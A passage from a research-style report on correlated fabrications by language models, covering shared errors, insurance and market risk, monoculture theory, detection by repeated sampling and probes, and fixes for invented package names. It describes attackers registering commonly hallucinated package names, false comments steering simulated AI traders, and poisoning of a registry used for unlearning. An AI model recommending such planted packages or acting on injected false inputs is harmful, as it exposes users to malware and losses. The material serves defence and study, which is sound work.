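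A high correlation doesn't imply a high collision probability, because a model that never learned someone's birthday may give every user a different wrong date.

Correlation doesn't change the expected number of false answers. If each one costs £10, the expected cost is £1,000 whatever *ρ* is. Correlation raises the expected harm only when harm grows faster than the number of people affected. If harm grew with the square of that number, for example, a *ρ* of 0.05 would make the expected harm about six times what it would be with independent errors. Correlation reduces the expected harm if harm levels off as more people are affected. For example, one public correction costs about the same whether ten people or a thousand received the falsehood.

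### Attacks, second opinions and false confirmation

An attacker who prepares for one falsehood reaches everyone who receives it. If an attack is worthwhile only when a false package name reaches at least 50 people, a model that gives the same name to 300 of every 1,000 users attracts an attacker, while a model that gives those 300 users 300 different names doesn't. Spreading errors over many names protects users less as the number of users grows or attacks take less effort. Package names take little effort to attack, but only about 1% of the invented names in Churilov's test became real packages within six months.

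Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. If a user and a checker each have an error rate *p*, the chance that both are wrong is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If a user and a checker each have an error rate of 10%, both are wrong 1% of the time when their errors are independent and 5.5% of the time when the correlation between their errors, *ρ*, is 0.5. With that correlation, the checker is wrong in 55% of the cases where the user is wrong, instead of 10%. The user may still notice a problem if the two wrong answers differ. If 60% of their joint errors match, the average in one leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, the user and checker agree on a falsehood 3.3% of the time and give different wrong answers 2.2% of the time.

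*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes this problem in an investment system where 21 AI agents build portfolios by different methods and another acts as chief investment officer. If they all use the same language model, shared errors could make the seemingly diverse portfolios "a single hidden bet" that the agents' reviews of one another would not fully detect. Conventional software calculates the portfolios, so the risk arises mainly where language models judge the results.

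People can also mistake repetition for independent confirmation. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a typical website repeats 90% of true claims on the subject and 10% of false ones. One website that makes the claim raises the odds that the claim is true to 9 to 1. Three independent websites raise them to 729 to 1. If all three copied their text from the same chatbot answer, the odds are still 9 to 1.

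The variance formula gives a rough way to discount correlated sources. For estimating an average, *n* equally reliable sources are worth

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. With a *ρ* of 0.5, ten sources are worth about 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two.

### Claims that arrive together

Insurers depend on most customers not having losses at the same time. An insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim, expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, a reserve of $130 million will almost always be enough. If they instead follow the pattern of frequent, moderate failures, claims will total about $600 million one year in six.

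Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* reports that Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the insurance broker Aon, thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a failure that caused a thousand losses at once.

In *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, a white paper from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, Hill and Pocock list false AI output among the liabilities that traditional policies may not recognise. According to Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, the paper warns that flaws in widely used models could cause losses across industries and countries. Property insurers can limit their exposure to a flood by covering buildings in different regions. Asia Insurance Review quotes a report stating that such methods don't work for AI, because companies in different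 places and industries may use the same model.

Many existing policies neither include nor exclude AI losses. Gallagher research cited in Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) found that one in five insurance professionals surveyed had customers with losses linked to AI. Insurers have responded in different ways:

- Exclusion. aicentral, in *The coverage gap*, reports that Verisk, which writes the standard wording for most US commercial insurers, published forms that let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover. AIG told regulators that it had no immediate plans to use its own proposed exclusions, according to Tom's Hardware.
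- Specialised cover. Munich Re and Greenlight Re insure some losses from errors by AI screening tools, according to Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*. Munich Re's Michael von Gablenz told the outlet that even the best model will sometimes hallucinate.
- Conditions on cover. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers should require safeguards, as they do for cyber insurance, so that one flaw is less likely to cause many claims.

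CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that the US government prepare to cover catastrophic, correlated losses that private insurers can't absorb, much as it does for nuclear accidents.

Financial regulators have raised related concerns. Canadian securities regulators warned that heavy reliance on a few AI models could affect how easily investors can trade and how sharply prices move, according to Lexpert's *Rising AI use may impact financial stability*. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, reported that limited data make market correlations and dependence on outside suppliers hard to track. In a letter to G20 finance ministers published in August, the Financial Stability Board (2026) put more emphasis on cyber risk from the most advanced models.

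These warnings are about shared technology in general. For example, Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* reports estimated losses of $5 billion to $15 billion from an outage at a technology provider in November 2025. Unlike an outage, which customers notice immediately, a false answer may go unnoticed for months.

Many fabrications concern only one company. Cursor's false login policy could lead to complaints against Cursor but not against a thousand other insured businesses. A false package name or an invented tax rule could affect all of them. An insurer could also face many correlated claims at once if each company's chatbot invented a different policy.

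### A simulated market

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether shared behaviour among AI traders would help or harm a financial market. They asked seven language models how they would trade in 64 scenarios and sampled each response five times. For each model, they subtracted the part of its trades that depended on the gap between an asset's price and its true value. They then measured how closely the remaining parts agreed.

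If each model's remaining behaviour has variance *σ*² and the average correlation is *ρ*, the average of *N* models has variance

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

Only the first part shrinks as *N* grows. Ross and colleagues estimated that a single model had a variance of 0.021 and that averaging any number of similar models could not reduce it below 0.010. More capable pairs of models were more strongly correlated, and coming from the same company made no significant difference. These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because the 21 pairs reuse the same seven models. The remaining behaviour could also include sensible reactions to recent price movements, so its correlation isn't necessarily a correlation of errors.

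The researchers then simulated a market for one asset, whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were language models and others bought and sold at random. As the share of language models grew, prices followed the true value more closely. In a market with no random traders, the average gap between price and value ranged from about 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model.

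In another version, every model also received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With these false comments, the gap grew as the share of language models rose, reaching five to seven times the level in a market of random traders. Only 42% to 68% of the language models' trades pushed the price towards its true value, compared with all of them when the comments were neutral.

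The false comments instructed the models to use a lower value, so the experiment resembles a search tool that shows everyone the same false page. It shows that the same agreement between models can help when their information is right and do great damage when it is wrong, but it doesn't show what happens when models invent a falsehood themselves.

### Two employers and one ranking

Most of the theory of monoculture concerns choosing among people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

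Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. These figures come from the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order in a ranking divides that ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 2 for the evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

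| | Competitor uses its own evaluator | Competitor uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 64.1 | 61.9 |

A firm gets a better employee on average by using the algorithm, whatever its competitor does. But if both firms use it, each gets 61.9, less than the 62.1 they would have had with their own evaluators. This happens because the firm that hires last has to take the algorithm's second choice. If the firms use separate rankings, they may disagree about the best candidate, and then the last firm gets its own first choice.

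Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm but the two firms together end up worse off. The loss is often small. It was about 4% in one of their examples, and in another, with three firms, each firm got 0.551 instead of 0.552. A much more accurate algorithm improves hiring even if every firm uses it. Under another common model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm has no effect, and under some conditions a firm is better off using the same ranking as its competitor.

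The result depends on competition, because a candidate hired by one firm is no longer available to the other. Installing a real software package doesn't stop anyone else from installing it, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to fabrications. But people can still weaken a group by each choosing the most accurate tool. Suppose two colleagues will avoid a mistake if either of them gets the right answer. If they use separate tools that are each wrong 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, both colleagues are wrong 1% of the time. If they switch to one tool that is wrong 8% of the time and always gives them the same answer, each makes fewer mistakes, but both are wrong 8% of the time.

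### Failing the same person everywhere

A rejected job applicant can try another employer, but this may not help if all employers use similar software. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, called this outcome homogenization and measured it as

share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

The denominator is the share we would expect if the failures were independent. If three employers each wrongly reject 20% of applicants, we would expect all three to reject the same 0.8%. If all three actually reject the same 4%, the ratio is 5.

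Bommasani and colleagues first tested the effect of shared training data. They trained simple classifiers to predict outcomes such as employment and health insurance, either on the same people's records or on separate samples from the same population. Classifiers trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often, although average error rates were almost identical in the two cases. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so a comparison of groups could miss people whom every classifier failed.

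The results for shared models were mixed. The researchers adapted CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to recognise earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Classifiers built on CLIP failed on the same photographs less often than classifiers trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that CLIP's broader training data kept its classifiers from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs.

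Failures also varied with the method of adaptation. Classifiers built by adding a final layer to an unchanged CLIP had more homogeneous failures than those built by adjusting the whole model. The same was true of RoBERTa, a language model. But leaving 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged gave about the same result as adjusting all of them, so the number of shared parameters doesn't predict how often systems fail together.

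We could apply the ratio to chatbots by counting questions instead of people. For two models with 10% error rates and a *ρ* of 0.5, the ratio is 5.5. But the objection by Jo and colleagues applies here too, since differences in question difficulty alone can push the ratio above 1. The ratio also counts two different falsehoods as a shared failure, so it can't distinguish a model that repeats the same fabrication from one that produces many different ones.

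### Fresh randomness and missing data

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether a developer with only one dataset can train several accurate classifiers that are rarely all wrong about the same person. It distinguishes errors caused by gaps in the data from errors caused by random choices during training.

Retraining on the same data doesn't fill gaps in that data. If a group makes up 0.1% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of its members, and every classifier trained on that sample may then fail on members of that group. With 5,000 people, the chance of including none falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the amount of data needed to reduce the chance of a joint failure to *γ* grows in proportion to log(1/*γ*).

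Retraining can help when random choices caused the error. Cohen and colleagues considered procedures that, with their random choices held fixed, usually make the same prediction from different samples. Let *q* be the chance that one classifier is wrong about a person, and *s* the chance that predictions from two samples differ. For most samples, the chance that *k* classifiers are all wrong is at most

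(2*q* + √*s*)^*k*

If *q* is 0.05 and *s* is 0.01, this limit is 0.2 for one classifier and about 0.0003 for five. Stability across samples means that most errors depend on the random choices. These change each time the developer trains a new classifier, so stability does not make the classifiers more alike.

Such stable procedures can require a lot of data. Unless a developer needs the stability for another reason, Cohen and colleagues recommend training each classifier on a separate portion of the data. Each may be less accurate than one trained on all the data, but their errors will overlap less. A shared pretrained model can give the classifiers another common weakness. Suppose half of all pretrained models lead to an error rate of 1% and the other half to 19%. Two classifiers are then both wrong 1% of the time if their pretrained models are chosen separately, but 1.81% of the time if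 they share one.

The proofs cover only yes-or-no classification, and Cohen and colleagues leave generated text to future work. But a similar distinction applies when someone repeats a question to a chatbot in a new session. Asking again may replace a false package name with the right one if the model sometimes gives the right one, but it is unlikely to produce the correct birthday if the model never learned it.

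### How selecting people differs from inventing facts

Employers usually have a fixed number of jobs to fill. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the same number of people will then be left without work whether the employers use one algorithm or many. The number of false answers isn't fixed, so if a better model gives fewer people a false package name, nobody else has to receive one instead.

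It is easier to check whether a name is invented than whether a hiring decision was wrong, since no record shows whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job. When two classifiers are both wrong, they often have to give the same answer because they have only a few possible outputs, whereas invented references mostly differ.

Bommasani and colleagues studied systems that repeatedly fail the same person, such as a job applicant, while a shared fabrication can harm thousands of different people once each. The closest equivalent to the applicant is someone who asks several chatbots about a legal deadline and gets a wrong date from all of them.

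### Errors that can be corrected for everyone

Hedden and Raghavan argue that relying on one algorithm may make faults easier to find and remove, because each outcome depends on a single ranking. With many algorithms, an unfair result may depend on how several rankings interact and which firm hires first.

Fabrications are easier to detect and correct when many users receive the same one. Suppose 1% of people who receive a false package name report it. If a model gives the same name to 300 users, the chance that at least one of them reports it is about 95%. If it gives each user a different name, each name has only a 1% chance of being reported. A registry could protect all 300 users by blocking one name in the first case, but would have to block 300 names in the second. Similarly, when Cursor's co-founder publicly denied the false login policy, that one correction applied to everyone who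 had been told about the policy.

An attacker can find a commonly fabricated package name as easily as a registry can, so the advantage depends on who acts first. A shared falsehood can also remain hidden, because users who compare answers will find that the answers match. When errors differ between users, two colleagues who get different package names know that at least one answer needs checking.

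Hedden and Raghavan also question how independent the alternatives would be, since human recruiters share biases and separate algorithms often learn from similar data. They show that one system can combine the strengths of many. They simulated firms hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates whose abilities the firms could only estimate. Hiring was best when every firm used the average of all the firms' estimates, slightly worse when each used its own, and worst when all relied on a single estimate.

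A chatbot service might be able to reduce false answers by combining the answers of several models. Every user would receive the same combined answer, so the remaining errors would be fewer but more widely shared. The service would also have to pay to run all the models, and Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that such combinations may be impractical.

### Diversifying models

Another option is to give different users different models. Suppose one model is wrong on 8% of questions and another on 10%, and each always gives the same answer to the same question. If everyone uses the better model, everyone is wrong on 8% of questions. If half use each model, the average error rate rises to 9%, but if the models' errors are independent, everyone is wrong on only 0.8% of questions, a tenth as many as before.

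Diversification helps less if the models make similar errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, everyone is wrong on about 4.9% of questions. The measured overlap between the best models suggests that diversification would often bring a partial improvement like this.

Ross and colleagues explain the limit by dividing a model's behaviour into three sources of variation: habits shared within its family of models, circumstances shared by all models, and its own randomness. If each contributes a third of the variance, the correlation is 2/3 between models of the same family and 1/3 between models of different families. Pairing models from different families removes the correlation caused by shared habits, but not the correlation caused by shared circumstances, such as a false news report that every model reads. *The Self Driving Portfolio* therefore recommends combining different language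 models with conventional software.

Using several models can help even when their outputs are partly correlated. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that language models' choices were much more alike than people's when neither had any reason to agree. But it also suggests that as the number of models grows, a job applicant is less likely to be rejected everywhere because of random errors. Asking several chatbots helps in the same way, if the user can recognise the right answer.

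Individual customers have little reason to pay for this variety. Someone who switches to a less accurate model gets more false answers, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to help in hiring, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom its rivals overlook. A user gains no similar advantage from receiving a different false reference than other users do. Competition between developers may make models more alike. According to Insurance Business, Gallagher Re's Ed Pocock warns that attempts to raise benchmark scores can erase useful differences between systems.

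### Randomising answers

A developer can also vary the answers of a single model. In the earlier example, the model assigns its three possible answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, which match each answer's chance of being true.

| | Always the most likely answer | Random choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user gets the right answer | 40% | 34.5% |
| Two users are both wrong | 60% | 43% |
| Two users get the same false answer | 60% | 22% |

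Random choice makes a shared falsehood much less likely but lowers each user's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. That might be worthwhile if the main danger were an attacker who could register only one of the names. It would be a poor choice for a question about a drug dose, where any wrong answer could hurt the patient.

Randomising a model's answers does least to prevent shared fabrications when the model strongly favours one false answer. If that answer has a probability of 0.99, two users whose answers are sampled independently will still both get it about 98% of the time.

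## Tests of recurrence as a way to detect fabrications

Most methods that detect fabrications without an outside source treat repetition as a sign of truth. A program asks a model the same question several times and accepts the answer that recurs. A correlated fabrication also recurs, so these methods are most likely to miss the falsehoods that reach the most people. Repetition could also help expose such falsehoods. If a package registry receives a thousand requests for a package that doesn't exist, something is probably sending people to it. But repetition helps to find fabrications only when someone also checks an outside record to see whether the name, reference or address exists.

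### Asking the same question again

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, tested the idea that a model states facts consistently if it has learned them but varies the details it invents. They had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and checked each sentence in three steps:

1. Generate 20 more passages from the same prompt at a temperature of 1.
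2. Ask a language model whether each new passage supports the sentence, and score 0 for yes and 1 for no.
3. Average the 20 scores. The closer the average is to 1, the more likely the sentence is to be false.

For example, a claim about someone's birthplace scores 0.85 if 17 of the 20 new passages don't support it. Human readers had found errors in 73% of the sentences, so guessing would score 73 on a measure where a perfect detector would score 100. The method scored 93.4.

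The researchers also compared the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the 20 samples. The correlation with human ratings of whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86, so even in this early test, an outside record predicted those ratings better than repetition did.

Two answers can mean the same thing in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore grouped answers by meaning. They drew ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. If *p*ⱼ is the share of answers in group *j*, the semantic entropy is

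−Σ *p*ⱼ log₂ *p*ⱼ

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. If the answers split into groups of five, three and two, the entropy is about 1.49, and a program could flag the answer as doubtful.

Researchers usually judge such methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording. Grouping by meaning can cause false alarms, however. One model dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. Both were right, but the method put them in different groups and flagged the answer.

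Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, applied a similar idea to citations. They asked GPT and Llama models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics and searched the web for each exact title. They then questioned each model about its own titles. They asked direct questions, such as whether a paper exists, ten times, and indirect questions, such as who wrote it, in three separate sessions. Models often gave different authors each time for an invented title, but the right authors for a real one.

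Some phantom references would probably pass this test. Both versions of "Education governance and datafication" named Ben Williamson as an author, and a model asked who wrote it might well name him every time, because he is the obvious candidate. The web search would now fail to expose the phantom too, since dozens of papers have cited it.

Later researchers have tried to make these methods more accurate or less computationally demanding. Repeated sampling requires several answers to check one, as *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) notes in its review of such methods, including SINdex, a 2025 successor to semantic entropy. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states and so avoid most of the extra sampling. *BEACON* (2026) combines 31 signals, including semantic entropy and whether an answer survives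 rewording. On its own benchmark, it reached an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.595 for semantic entropy alone.

### Errors that come back every time

Farquhar and colleagues used repeated sampling to detect only wrong answers that change with irrelevant details, such as the random seed, and wrote that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) makes the same criticism of SelfCheckGPT.

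Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in *Too Consistent to Detect* by comparing each model's most likely answer with 15 more answers drawn at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if the first answer was wrong and all 16 answers meant the same thing. These errors include real but incorrect answers as well as fabrications.

The researchers counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A larger share of the bigger models' errors would therefore pass a repetition test. These models are now old, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

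The definition is also strict. If a model gives a false answer with 90% probability, all 15 further samples will match it only about 21% of the time. That error would usually count as inconsistent, even though nine in ten users would receive it.

Tan and colleagues then tested several detectors on four models. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across the models and both question sets.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
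| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe of the model's internal states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| That probe combined with a probe of a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on self-consistent errors, because the researchers had selected errors that didn't vary across repeated answers. It sometimes did worse than guessing because right answers do vary a little. The results for the other detectors are more informative, because those detectors don't compare repeated answers and still all did worse on self-consistent errors. These errors are apparently harder than other errors to distinguish from right answers using a model's internal states.

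The last row of the table shows results for the researchers' proposed remedy. They give the question and answer to a second model, train a probe on that model's internal states and combine the probe's score with the first probe's. The second model helps because the errors one model repeats often differ from those another repeats. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time.

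The 9.6% is far below the 60% agreement Kim and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions that both models missed. But it covers every question on which Qwen repeated an error, and Llama had to produce the same error in its own words every time.

Large second models worked best. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination did not use the first model's probe. This suggests that someone using a closed commercial model could check its answers with an open one, although training the probe would require a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

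Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, tried to change the model that produces the errors. On one set of questions, about 12% of the false answers from Llama 3 8B were identical in all ten samples. They trained models to express right answers in many ways, which also made the meaning of false answers vary more. For Llama, semantic entropy's AUROC on trivia questions rose from 0.778 to as much as 0.816. For a Qwen model it rose from 0.732 to 0.839, but ordinary fine-tuning alone raised it to 0.803.

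Such training should also lower the collision probability. But each version of a repeated falsehood would then appear less often in pooled data, so a provider might find the falsehood harder to notice.

### Repeated and missing from the record

Repetition is a very poor sign that a reference is fabricated. In Naser's audit, 88.9% of the references that a model gave in at least two of three runs matched a real work, so a rule that treated every repeated reference as false would be right at most 11% of the time.

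An existence check removes those 889 and leaves 111 unmatched references. Naser's web search, which left out near matches, found that 10.7% of the references with the lowest match scores were real. At that rate, the 111 would include about 12 real works and 99 fabrications. With near matches included, about 60% of all the unmatched references were probably real.

Real references are also more likely to repeat, so a repeated reference is even less likely to be fabricated. The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions.

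| Assumption about the 111 repeated, unmatched references | Real | Fabricated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10.7% are real | 12 | 99 |
| About 60% are real, as in the whole unmatched group | 66 | 45 |
| The same, but real ones are five times as likely to repeat | 98 | 13 |

The factor of five is illustrative, but in the earlier estimate from the same audit, matched references reappeared roughly six times as often as unmatched ones. Someone would therefore need to check the 111 by hand before calling them fabricated, which is much less work than checking all 1,000.

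Naser also trained a classifier to identify likely phantom references without searching a database, using features such as the number of authors, the year and the wording of the title. It had an AUROC of 0.876, and averaged 0.834 on models that were not in its training data. Naser estimates that it could cut database searches by 40% to 60%. After this step, Naser proposes keeping the references that several models produce and checking those against a database. The database check is essential because several models can produce the same phantom.

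Existence checks are more reliable for packages, because a registry either contains a name or doesn't. Churilov sent 14,821 automated requests to PyPI and npm, at no more than one per second to each. A reply that the page existed counted as "exists", a "not found" reply counted as "absent", and anything else, such as a server error, counted as "unknown". Counting errors as "absent" would misreport real packages as fabrications whenever the registry had a fault.

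### What pooling adds

A single user can see only a few samples, but a provider can compare answers given to thousands of people. Suppose a model gives a particular false name in 0.1% of sessions. If one user draws 20 samples, the name has a 2% chance of appearing. In 10,000 independent sessions, it has about a 97% chance of appearing at least five times.

| Chance of the fabrication in each session | Appears at least once in 20 samples | Appears at least five times in 10,000 sessions |
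| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 97% |
| 1% | 18% | Nearly 100% |

A user who has received the 0.1% fabrication may not need pooled data to doubt it. The name will probably be missing from 20 further samples, so SelfCheckGPT would flag it. A provider doesn't need to see the name twice either, because a single lookup can show that it doesn't exist. Pooling is mainly useful for ranking fabrications by how many people they reach, so that developers and registries know which to fix first.

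For package names, such a ranking could help a lot. The 104 names that all five models Churilov tested invented accounted for 42% of the false mentions. Four of these names belong to an npm namespace that the organisation behind the Ember web framework controls, so no outsider could register them. Blocking the other 100 would cover about 40% of the false mentions.

Ranking would help less with references, because most phantoms seem to reach few people. Correcting the 100 most common might leave nearly all the others uncorrected. Phantoms that reach many people, such as the Williamson phantom, would still be worth finding.

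The sessions also have to be relevant. An average shared name in Churilov's test would appear only about 1.3 times in 10,000 varied programming responses, so a provider would need around 100,000 responses to be confident of seeing it five times. Harm depends on severity as well as frequency, so a false drug dose that reaches ten people may deserve attention before a false book title that reaches a thousand.

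### Who could count them

Several kinds of organisation have records in which a repeated fabrication could appear.

| Organisation | What it could count | What its records would leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | False names in its models' answers, and all the answers without them | What users did with the answers |
| Package registry | Requests for packages that don't exist | People who never tried to install the package |
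| Reference resolver, such as the DOI system | Requests for identifiers that lead nowhere | References without an identifier |
| Website | Visits to missing pages and attempts to use missing features | People who believed a claim but never visited |
| Library | Requests for works that no catalogue lists | Readers who copied the reference without looking for it |

Only the provider could calculate a rate, but a registry or library could combine evidence from users of every model. Each provider would normally see only the evidence from users of its own models.

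The clearest documented case is Soundslice, whose founder spotted the effects of ChatGPT's false claim in the site's error logs. In another documented case, Churilov ranked names by repetition and gave the list to a registry, but the names came from test prompts instead of users' sessions. Churilov recommends that future studies also monitor whether people register the names. The other possibilities in the table are proposals based on records that these organisations could keep, and some organisations may already use them privately.

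Requests for missing packages would contain much noise. Programmers mistype names, and a badly configured computer may request a company's internal package from the public registry. One automated coding agent could request the same false name thousands of times, so a registry would need to count separate users or organisations instead of requests. Reference resolvers would face similar problems, since software can cut off the end of a real DOI, as it did in İlter's audit.

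### Privacy, wording and missing records

A provider can count fabrications without keeping whole conversations. A program could extract package names or references from each answer, check whether they exist, and store only those it can't find, with a count for each. The provider could let staff see a name only after it had appeared in answers to, say, 20 separate accounts. Without such a limit, the list could expose an unreleased product or a private person's name. Twenty employees of one company could still push an internal name over the limit, so counting organisations instead of accounts would be safer. Scrambling the names before storing them would add little protection, because someone could scramble a list of likely names the same way and look for matches.

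Fabrications are harder to count the more their wording varies. Package names are easy to count because PyPI ignores capitalization and treats hyphens, underscores and full stops alike. References need looser matching. Requiring every field to match would miss the link between the two versions of the Williamson phantom, while comparing only topics might merge a phantom with a real article. False policies would need grouping by meaning, which is prone to the kind of error that semantic entropy produced on BSkyB's launch date.

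Some true claims appear in no public record. A company may use private packages, and many reports and old books have no entry in a scholarly database. For a claim such as Cursor's supposed login policy, there may be no record to search, and only the company can say whether it is true. A provider could ask the company about a claim that recurs often, but it would have to choose which of the many unconfirmed claims to ask about.

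Another limit of existence checks is that they can detect invented names but not false descriptions of real things. A real article may not support the claim it is cited for, and a real package may do something quite different from how the model's output describes it.

### When someone registers the name

A fabricated package name passes an existence check once someone registers it, so the check is least reliable for the names that attackers choose to register. In Churilov's test, however, people registered only about 1% of the invented names.

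If a provider recorded a nonexistent package name 500 times in May and someone registered it in June, that history would be a reason for caution even though the package now exists. A user who checks the name in July can't tell from the registry alone when it first appeared, but a pooled record would show this. A new package may still be legitimate, so the dates can only show which packages need inspection.

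A name can also exist because it once belonged to malware. When npm removes a malicious package, it may leave an empty placeholder under the same name. Thirteen of the names Churilov's models produced led to such placeholders, and all of them would have passed a check that only tests whether a name exists.

### Blocking the names

A registry can protect users by blocking the registration of fabricated names. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names and also rejects some names that are too close to existing ones. After Churilov reported the Python names that all five models had apparently invented, PyPI's security team replied that these measures left 41 of them open to registration. Churilov's earlier paper reported 109 such names and the stored data contain 121, so an outsider could not have registered roughly two-thirds of them.

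This doesn't show that PyPI blocked those names because models invent them, and the team didn't say which 41 remained. For npm, the security company Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 names on the original list. Reporting them to npm itself was harder because its security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports.

A block protects users of every model, including old versions that nobody will update. The model still produces the false name, but the installation fails. Blocking also keeps the existence check accurate, because the name stays missing. Honest developers can't use a blocked name either, so it makes sense to block the most repeated names first instead of every name a model has ever invented.

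### Training the model to stop

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, developed a method called adaptive unlearning that changes the model itself. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes code for a set of prompts and lists the packages it needs.
2. A program looks up each package in a saved copy of PyPI's list.
3. Training makes the invented names less likely and the real ones more likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the original model would write.
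4. When a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds of training on it, the model rewords it and the process continues.

In one example, when asked for a web framework, the model initially recommended the invented packages wsgi and asgi. During training, their probabilities fell towards zero, while those of two real packages, uvicorn and wsgiref, rose to nearly 1.

The researchers tested two DeepSeek models on Python tasks:

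| | 7B model | 16B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented packages before | 21.23% | 27.75% |
| Invented packages after | 2.56% | 6.13% |
| Average coding score before | 67.0% | 77.4% |
| Average coding score after | 68.6% | 73.2% |

This is a much better trade-off than in the 2024 study, where fine-tuning on valid packages halved a DeepSeek model's coding score. Rewording the prompts seems important. In a separate comparison, training with six rounds of rewording lowered the rate to 3.9%, while training without rewording left it above 10%.

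The test was narrow, though. The researchers trained on 20 prompts chosen because they produced many invented names, and tested on two new wordings of each, so the results show that the improvement survives rewording but not that it extends to unrelated tasks. The researchers also don't report whether the remaining invented names became more concentrated or less, so we can't calculate how far the collision probability fell.

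Adaptive unlearning depends on the existence check in step 2. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the program will class it as real, and training will make the model recommend it more often. Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning and warn that nothing in the process would reveal it. They recommend using a copy of the registry audited for such packages. A sensible place to start the audit would be names with a long record of being both missing from the registry and frequently recommended.

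Providers could instead check every answer before the user sees it. That could catch names that training missed, but it takes extra time, needs access to the registry and may have to reject several attempts in a row. The researchers suggest that providers could use unlearning to deal with fabrications that users report between releases. Pooled counts could help choose the prompts for unlearning, although nobody has tested the two together.

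### A direct test

None of these experiments measures whether pooling answers from different users finds fabrications that other methods miss. A direct test could use 300 tasks: 100 that require packages, 100 that require references and 100 about the products of companies that have agreed to confirm the facts. For each task, 50 people would write a request in their own words, and each of five models would answer every request 20 times, each time in a new session, for a total of 1.5 million answers. Churilov's 199,840 responses cost about $1,160, so at similar prices these might cost around $9,000. Paying people to write the requests and check the answers would cost much more.

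The experimenters would divide the 50 writers into two groups. They would use the first group's sessions to find and rank fabrications, and the second group's sessions to check whether the same fabrications appeared for other people. Each group would provide 500 sessions per task and model. With that many sessions, a fabrication that has a 2% chance of appearing in each one would have about a 97% chance of appearing at least five times. Finding rarer fabrications would require more writers or more repetitions.

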